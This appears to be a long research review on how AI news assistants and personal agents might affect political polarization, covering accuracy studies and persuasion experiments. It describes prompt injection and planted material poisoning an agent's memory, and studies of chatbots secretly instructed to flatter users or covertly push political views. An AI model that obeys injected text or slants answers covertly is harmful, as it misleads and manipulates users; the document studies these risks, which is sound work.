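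The agent also needs access to what people post and publish. Platforms have good reason to block it, because it would show users their content without the ads. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from doing this. A recent American case about shopping helps the agents' side. Amazon had won an order that stopped an AI tool made by Perplexity from buying things on its site for users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that an appeals court cancelled the order, saying Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.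 The ruling concerned a preliminary order, and a right to visit a site would not oblige the site to make visits easy.

A third requirement is private memory, which Kapoor and colleagues would keep on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. But privacy alone would not give users control. *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for shaping social media feeds, argues that users need to see the agent's assumptions about what it should do, along with the source, age and effect so far of each one. The assumptions shown must also be the ones that determine the ranking. Otherwise someone could delete "interested in border crime" from a list and keep getting the same stories.

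Finally, users must be able to switch agents. An agent that has learned about someone for years gives better service than a new one, which makes it hard to leave, even for a more trustworthy rival. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want people to have the right to take their data with them. *PILOT* notes that platforms may prefer to keep their models of users' preferences to themselves.

Meeting all these conditions would still not guarantee a loyal agent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problem of making an agent reliably act for its user, and that a company may start out building advocates and later change its mind.

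### Cost, effort, hijacking and one-sided news

Language models cost more to run than the ranking software that platforms have refined over two decades. An agent that considered 1,000 articles of 800 words every morning would have to process 800,000 words for one person before writing anything. Lazar and colleagues suggest letting a small model make a shortlist for a stronger one. If the small model picked 50 articles by their headlines, the stronger one would read only 40,000 words, but the agent would have rejected 95% of the articles without reading them. Lazar and colleagues expect costs to keep falling, and in July 2025 they thought it plausible that the best models of the time would run on personal devices within two years. Kapoor and colleagues, including Lazar, wrote the same year that they expected advocates to need outside computing power for some time.

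The effort required of users may be harder to reduce. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) says that people overwhelmingly want more control over their social media feeds, but Lazar and colleagues note that few use the controls they have. Poor controls may be part of the reason, since most only remove unwanted posts. Many people in the *PILOT* study wanted a more balanced or varied feed, which is hard to get by blocking one kind of post at a time. An agent could follow a request for balance directly, but Lazar and colleagues admit there is "no easy solution" to the burden on users.

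A user who gives few instructions leaves more of the choice to the model. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared pages that AI agents selected for 1,000 users with pages that matched the users' own observed preferences. The agents' selections were less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations for a generic agent and 0.08 for one with a description of the user. The differences are small, and the study was not about news. The results suggest that agents could nudge people towards a common selection without anyone intending it, which would favour the convergence view. They also suggest that a good description of the user removes much of the effect.

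Hijacking is a more serious problem for an agent than for an ordinary feed. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading, so a hostile web page can contain text that the model treats as a command, an attack called prompt injection. Some personal agents already summarise social media every morning and remember what they read, and *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) warns that biased material planted in posts can enter that memory. It could then slant later summaries, long after the original post has gone. Lazar and colleagues call the threat serious but "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That seems to understate the threat from agents that can also send messages or spend money, though an agent that only reads and summarises can do less harm.

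Some users will want one-sided news. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (2026), people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot for checking headlines. Most partisans chose their own side's chatbot (88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives), and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one.

Lazar and colleagues reply that people can already shut themselves off from other views and mostly don't. They add that agents can follow instructions to include variety, and that rules could forbid the worst designs. But if a user still wants only one side after thinking about it, somebody has to decide whether the agent should obey. Lazar's earlier essay allows guardians to be "modestly paternalistic", provided they are open about it. This would give the designer some of the control the proposal was supposed to give the user. An agent that obeyed completely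 would produce what the flattery view predicts, at least for users who asked for only one side.

### The factual questions that divide the four views

The control view is harder to test than the others because it predicts different results under different controllers. It does require that controllers can change an assistant's political answers without losing most of their users. The main factual disagreements between the four views are these:

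1. **How accurately do assistants report the news, and what do they change in it?** The convergence view needs them to be more reliable than whatever they replace.
2. **How far can assistants change political opinions, and for how long?** If the changes are small or soon fade, the small-effects view gains, whichever way the assistants push.
3. **Do assistants favour one political side?** If they all lean the same way, they may draw people together around that position. Different leanings could keep the camps apart.
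4. **Do assistants tell users what they already believe?** The flattery view depends on this most, especially for assistants with long memories.
5. **Did earlier algorithms create filter bubbles?** A filter bubble is a narrow range of information that results from an algorithm's choices for a user. If people's own choices did more to narrow their news, social media is a weaker precedent for the flattery view.
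6. **What happens to polarization when software chooses or rewrites the news?** Experiments with feeds, including ones that users choose for themselves, are the closest available test of personal agents.
7. **Who sets an assistant's political behaviour?** The convergence view relies on commercial pressure to restrain owners, while the warning form of the control view assumes that it often won't.
8. **What does the law require?** Rules on bias, disclosure, access and switching affect how much control companies, governments and users each have.

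## How accurately assistants report the news, and what they change in it

Published estimates of how often assistants get the news wrong range from about one answer in twenty to nearly one in two. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as an error. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists grade whole answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) compared browsers' AI summaries with the original articles, sentence by sentence.

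| Study | Task | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | Answer a news question in its own words, with sources | A significant problem with accuracy, sourcing, context or the handling of opinion | 45% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Choose one of five answers | A wrong choice | 4% to 31% of questions, depending on the chatbot |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise the article open in the browser | A sentence that the article does not support | 17% of sentences |

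Reported error rates depend as much on whether a study counts sentences or whole summaries as on the standard it applies. In a sample that Xia and colleagues checked by hand, summaries averaged just under ten sentences. If unsupported sentences were distributed at random, about 85% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Only 2.5% of sentences contradicted the article outright, but by the same calculation about 22% of summaries would contain at least one of those. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, so the real shares are likely lower. Even so, a study that failed a summary for a single bad sentence would have reported a much higher error rate from the same data.

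### What the broadcasters' journalists marked down

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and each came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Search Engine Journal notes that many broadcasters normally block assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. Journalists from the participating broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

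In the toolkit published with their report, the BBC and EBU define a "significant" issue as one that could materially mislead the user. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind, including minor ones. Significant sourcing issues were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These included links to pages that did not support the claim and claims with no link at all. Accuracy issues came next at 20%, followed by missing context at 14%.

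| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini scored poorly mostly because of problems with its sources. On accuracy alone, all four assistants had significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. That range is probably a better guide than the 45% for readers who never open the links. Such readers are common, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

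Many of the factual errors came from old information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. Assistants also made errors with quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity made up two quotations and reworded a third.

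The assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly or mixed facts with opinion, as much of the political news in a daily briefing does. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The graders' employers have an interest in the result. In their report, they ask for more control over how assistants use their journalism and for regulators to consider action. Also, nobody graded newspaper articles or pages of search results by the same standards, so the study cannot show whether assistants are less reliable than the sources they replace, and the convergence view depends on that comparison.

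The assistants were improving at the time. The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, and in its part of the new study the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%. After publication, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). It seems no later round had appeared by the following summer, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cites the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe assistants from the spring of 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

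### Same-day news and the search behind it

Suzgun and colleagues tested newer models with 2,100 questions about specific details in fresh BBC stories. The stories came from six regional services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, over fourteen days in February 2026. One question asked which city would host the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. On a roughly comparable test in 2022, the best systems scored about 60%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

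Real users don't give an assistant five answers to choose from. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and average accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 70% without. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same, and the stronger ones lost less (13 percentage points for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro). Without the options, nearly three answers in ten were wrong, which removes much of the apparent conflict with the broadcasters' study, although the questions asked about finer details than most people would.

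The researchers then classified all 1,497 errors from the February test. In 38.8% of them, the search found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the right subject that gave different details, and the chatbot repeated them. The chatbot misread the right page in only 3.3% of errors. With web search off, the chatbots correctly answered 51% to 61% of the questions about the United States and Canada, compared with 89% to 97% with search on. An assistant's accuracy on today's news therefore depends mostly on what its search finds.

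Search worked badly in Hindi, and every chatbot was least accurate in that language. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. For one question, based on a BBC Hindi article that said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, the chatbots found English pages that said 10% to 12% and answered from those. Across the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are hard to find in any language, and the researchers sent all their questions from American servers, which may have favoured English pages. Users in India might get better results. Still, the finding weakens the hope that assistants will give everyone equally good information, because the quality depends on how well search engines cover a user's language.

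Chatbots also differ in the sources they cite. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site and some companies comply. Claude was also the only chatbot that cited no Guardian articles in four of the six regions. GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera for Arabic questions. The companies do not tell people about these differences when people choose a chatbot.

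This weakens Matthews's comparison of assistants with the old American television networks, which shared their sources. The assistants still agreed on most of the facts in this test, since most of them answered most questions correctly. Differences in sources probably matter more on disputed subjects, where they support the control view, because whoever decides which sites an assistant can read has some influence over its answers.

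### Wrong premises and missing evidence

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write 100 questions that each got one fact wrong, and added "insufficient information" as a sixth answer option. One question asked what share of the conservative plan Project 2025 the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave the figure as 53% but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform.

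Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions did much worse when the questions contained a false premise, with scores ranging from 70% for Grok 4 to 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5 did little better than chance and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but answered correctly only 46% of the time, because it often chose a wrong option even after detecting the problem. In a normal conversation, it might have warned the user.

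This test is harsh because it scored the answer "53%" in the example as a complete failure, although the number was right and the organisation was wrong. The questions were all in English, and errors invented by a model may differ from the ones real users make. Still, the result supports the flattery view, and tests of political opinion could miss this kind of flattery because an assistant can defer to a user's version of events without agreeing with any of their opinions. Someone who asks for details about a rumour may get an answer that treats the rumour as true.

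Assistants seem to handle false claims better when the claims have already spread widely. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots on foreign propaganda and found that they mostly debunked it and did better than search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). This is probably because a search can find rebuttals of a well-known false claim, but not of a detail that one user has misremembered.

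Assistants also tend to guess when they should say that they cannot find an answer, and they now rarely decline a question. In the broadcasters' study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first test. The study's report cites NewsGuard's tests on false claims in the news, in which non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, after chatbots gained live web search. It also cites OpenAI's researchers, who think models learn to guess because training and tests reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance.

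In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about party positions. They took parties' official statements from the German and Dutch elections of 2025 and gave each model a passage to answer from, so a poor search could not cause the errors. They then made the evidence worse by removing the key passage, making it vague, or adding a second passage that contradicted it. Three smaller models judged whether each answer was faithful to the evidence, free of slant and no more certain than the evidence allowed.

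GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash averaged 97% on the German questions when given clear evidence. The average fell to 86% when the key passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when the passages contradicted each other. Irrelevant passages made almost no difference. These scores combine several qualities, so 80% does not mean that one answer in five was false. But the pattern matches Suzgun and colleagues' finding that models handled good evidence well and were much less dependable without it. Peters and colleagues also found that the failures changed with the party's name, which suggests that the models filled gaps with what they already associated with that party. A voter who asks about a small party with a vague manifesto may therefore get the model's general impression of that party, presented as the party's policy.

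Assistants make mistakes even on questions about how to vote, which have more definite answers. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products before the American midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report of the study, says that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

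These errors do not obviously favour either party, so we can learn little about polarization from them. But they weaken the argument that commercial pressure will make assistants accurate, because such pressure should make them accurate on checkable facts like registration deadlines.

### What a summary does to an article

When an assistant summarises an article that the user has open, it doesn't need to search for it, so search errors can't affect the summary. Xia and colleagues tested the summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet on 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. They collected 41,331 summaries in February and March 2026.

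On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in its summary, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 14.7%. Many in that last group were loosely worded or added background that was usually true. Less than 1% of all sentences were outright inventions. Edge was the most accurate at 88.3%, and Chrome was the least accurate at 76.6%. Accuracy was almost the same for left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets.

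The summaries were also milder than the articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got less slanted summaries, while about 95% of neutral articles got neutral ones. Anger changed most, with the summaries toning it down for 56.1% of angry articles and adding it to only 2.3% of the others. This softening was weakest for fear, which the summaries reduced for 21.2% of fearful articles and added to 11.7% of those that had none.

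Some of the apparent calming may be measurement error. Another model, GPT-5.2, labelled slant and anger, and it matched human readers about 80% of the time in a check of 25 articles and their summaries. If it wrongly called a neutral article slanted but labelled the summary correctly, the summary would seem to have reduced the slant. But wrongly calling a neutral summary slanted would make slant seem to have been added, and that result was much less common, so error probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

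The summaries treated the parties differently. They were more neutral than the original for 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans, but for only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the shares were nearly the same (34.9% and 33.3%). All three browsers toned down favourable coverage of Republicans more than hostile coverage. Edge also reduced slant in 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, a gap the other two did not show.

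Xia and colleagues warn that this may reflect how journalists write about each party more than any bias in the summaries. For example, a short summary will drop praise for a Republican if it consists mainly of admiring adjectives, but an accurate summary has to keep criticism that consists mainly of reported facts, such as a court ruling against a Republican politician. That could explain the pattern the browsers share, but it explains less well why Edge differs so much from the others when all three summarised the same articles. A company's choices seem to matter there, as one would expect on the control view.

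Overall, these results favour the convergence view, especially on affective polarization. Someone who reads a partisan site through summaries gets a calmer version of it, although the site still chooses the stories. But 78% of the most engaging articles received a duller summary, and readers may lose useful information as a result. Xia and colleagues point out that an angry or urgent tone can show readers how much an event matters. They measured only the text, so it is still unknown whether calmer summaries make readers calmer.

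### What users learn

An assistant that makes many mistakes can still leave people better informed if it is right more often than they were. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether assistants leave people better informed. The lead authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

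In a survey of 2,499 eligible voters just after the British general election of July 2024, 32% of chatbot users said they had used chatbots to look into political issues or current affairs before the election. That comes to 13% of eligible voters. The 13% is much higher than the Reuters Institute's figure of 4% for weekly news use in Britain, but the question was broader and the survey followed a national campaign. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 87% rated them accurate and 62% thought they were politically neutral.

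The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the first, 1,147 participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an ordinary search engine, and then rated the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how much answers would change without research.

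Both groups learned a little. On a seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 respectively. The gaps between the groups were too small for the researchers to tell statistically whether either method worked better. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search users about 20.

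Researching these topics also moved people towards progressive views, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. This suggests that the shift came from the information they found, or from the choice of topics and statements, rather than from the chatbots' politics.

In the remaining trials, 1,711 people used GPT-4o. Some had a version secretly instructed to support whatever the user already believed, and others had one secretly instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither produced a measurable difference in what people believed compared with the ordinary version. This counts against the flattery view, but only for short sessions in which people had set out to research a topic. It is weaker evidence about a user who talks to the same flattering assistant every day for a year.

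The trials fit the small-effects view best. Replacing a search engine with an assistant seems to leave people about as well informed as before, at least when they look something up on purpose. The trials give less support to the convergence view, though a search engine is hard to improve on.

*The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, by Conner-Simons, describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their images were real. Participants were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them during a session, but this does not show that they became better at judging news on their own. A person who always asks an assistant whether a story is true gets little practice at deciding alone, and would be poorly prepared when the assistant was wrong.

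## How far assistants can change political opinions

In Luettgau and colleagues' trials, chatbots helped people look things up, and any change in political opinion was a by-product. Other researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds, and their results indicate roughly how large the effect could be if a company or government tried to do the same.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

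Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word argument by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This supports the argument, made against the small-effects view, that assistants can persuade more than advertisements because they can respond to what people say. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

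Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
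| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, apparently differed only in their post-training. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed, but an ordinary product update seems to have increased persuasiveness by more than would be expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

For the second method in the table, the researchers trained another model to predict which draft reply would change the person's opinion most. This made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Many more people can therefore build persuasive chatbots, not only the few companies that can afford to train the largest models.

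Tailoring messages to the individual added less than a point to their persuasive effect, whichever method the researchers used, even when the model knew the person's age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion. This is somewhat reassuring about assistants with long memories. But no participant had confided in the chatbot for a year, and a personal agent might learn things more useful for persuasion than someone's age and party.

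The chatbots that gave the most information were the most persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse. For example, moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than telling the model to be persuasive.

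*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing chatbots with human experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the chatbots still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a chatbot produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human speed and length, their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Because the researchers limited both together, we cannot tell which mattered more. In another experiment, the chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, so the effects extend beyond answers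 on a rating scale.

Telling a model to rely on information does not always make it more persuasive, though. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction. It left Claude Sonnet 4's effect almost unchanged and reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. If a model already gives many facts, adding more may not make it much more persuasive.

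### The cost in accuracy

The persuasive chatbots in the 2025 experiments were mostly accurate, with 81% of their claims rated more true than false. But the changes that made them more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When told to rely on facts, the newer version got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions.

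Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. In these conditions the chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the chatbots averaged 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

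False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Models likely make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce many for one side.

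This trade-off would make some campaigns easier to catch, since fact-checkers could look for a rise in errors. But they would find nothing to correct if a chatbot told the truth selectively, for example by giving someone ten accurate arguments against an immigration bill and none in favour.

### Candidates and votes

People usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about policy details. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

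In one study, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The study put such effects at about four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to Science in Poland. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, notes that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

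Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people who talked with one candidate's chatbot to those who talked with the rival's.

| Candidate | Extra share who would vote for them (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris, United States | 3.1 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 |
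| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 |

The chatbots were also more persuasive when they could use facts. In Canada, people became 7.2 points more likely to choose Poilievre after talking with a chatbot that argued for him, but only 2.5 points more likely when it had to avoid facts and evidence. Lin and colleagues report that in all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suspect that this reflects imbalances in the models' knowledge.

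Chatbots also affected people who already supported the candidate the chatbot promoted. In the United States, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote, and the increase was 2.4 points for Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris one. This gives the flattery view some support, because an assistant that agrees with its users might make them more politically active without changing their opinions. The evidence is weaker in Canada, where there was no clear overall effect on turnout, and in Poland, where an effect appeared only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

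The participants had agreed to take part and knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as the journal's press release on Nature Asia notes. A survey also ensures that people see the message, whereas they can ignore a real campaign. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a short campaign video raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 points for the chatbots. The video's effect is suspiciously large. Kalla, who helped run this experiment, also worked with Broockman on the analysis that put the average effect of real campaigns on votes at zero. Opinions on tuition are probably easier to change than votes, but much of the difference may be because participants had to watch the video.

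### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, and those who already had another assistant could transfer their preferences from it.

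The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, briefly, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey.

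The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert effect on opinion is only just distinguishable from zero, and the one-point effect on the vote is not distinguishable from zero.

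Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then put an economic story in everyone's daily digest and added suggested topics to the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

If the whole effect came from the people who were exposed, dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives an average effect of about 0.06 standard deviations among them. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068 because they count only conversations in which the assistant argued for its assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, so they divide by 0.51.

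Both figures are less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. If everyone who saw the covert argument had moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the group average would have been about 0.18, five times the measured effect. Lack of exposure therefore explains only part of the difference. The covert argument was also much weaker, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

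Timing explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. If the open effect faded as quickly as those Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, it would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations after a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but did not run it, so nobody knows how much of either effect lasted. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. People's own conversations determined whether they were in this group, so this is only weak evidence that recent exposure matters.

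Repeating the argument didn't seem to make it more persuasive. The weekly surveys show no sign of an effect building up. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

In the simple model of convergence and flattery, each conversation moved a user a tenth of the way towards the assistant's answer. If a typical participant began three points from the position the assistant was arguing for, the open conversation moved them about a sixth of the way, and eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them about a sixtieth. A tenth may be reasonable for the immediate effect of a conversation about politics, but it is far too high for a passing remark. The model also let the effects of ten conversations add up, which did not happen in these results.

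### How far the field experiment generalises

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. Their results are good evidence that the effects are small when a company has its assistant slip an opinion into conversations about something else. A company that wanted a larger effect would need its assistant to raise politics more often or argue harder, and both would be easier to notice. For example, Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa in May 2025 attracted attention very quickly.

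Even the restrained assistant aroused some suspicion. People in the covert group were more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, with each difference about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. At least over eight weeks, the commercial penalty appeared only in what people said they would do.

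Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the subject comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers expect smaller effects on more polarised issues or in a prominent election.

Other features made persuasion harder. Participants had used the assistant for only about a month beforehand and knew they might see persuasive material. The hidden instructions were mild and did not involve post-training, which had some of the largest effects in the 2025 experiments. The company in this scenario also cared about just one policy. A company that favoured a party could slant answers on immigration, taxes and crime at once, though Velez and colleagues point out that this would give outside auditors more chances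 to detect it.

The daily digest is especially relevant to personal agents. It helped raise exposure even though the researchers used it only to start conversations, and everyone got the same story. An agent that writes the briefing could slant the briefing itself, which would expose every reader to the slant, but the experiment did not test this.

### Slanted answers to users' own questions

The basic income experiment also leaves out users who ask about politics, who give a news assistant its most obvious opportunity to change opinions. Someone who asks what an immigration bill would do wants several paragraphs on that subject, so the assistant doesn't have to bring it up. Such questions are a minority of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social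 issues, and about 0.5% on elections or voting.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this case. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the same assistant. For half of the participants, the assistant had hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health and to look for supporting sources. It gave the other half a balanced account.

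The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight weeks of remarks about basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was about 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. But eight weeks after the slanted answers stopped, people who had received them were still less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful.

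Velez and colleagues regard this test as closer to open persuasion because they told people what to discuss, but the slant was hidden and still persuaded people. In the main experiment, the open conversation had a much larger effect than the covert remarks, but the two also differed in length, focus and timing, so the result does not show that hiding an argument weakens it.

The secretly one-sided chatbot in Luettgau and colleagues' trials had no such effect. But those trials measured belief in true and false statements, which may be harder to change than a general opinion about social media. The social media test was also larger, but its researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. So the evidence on hidden slant in answers to users' own questions, the case that matters most for the control view, is thin and mixed.

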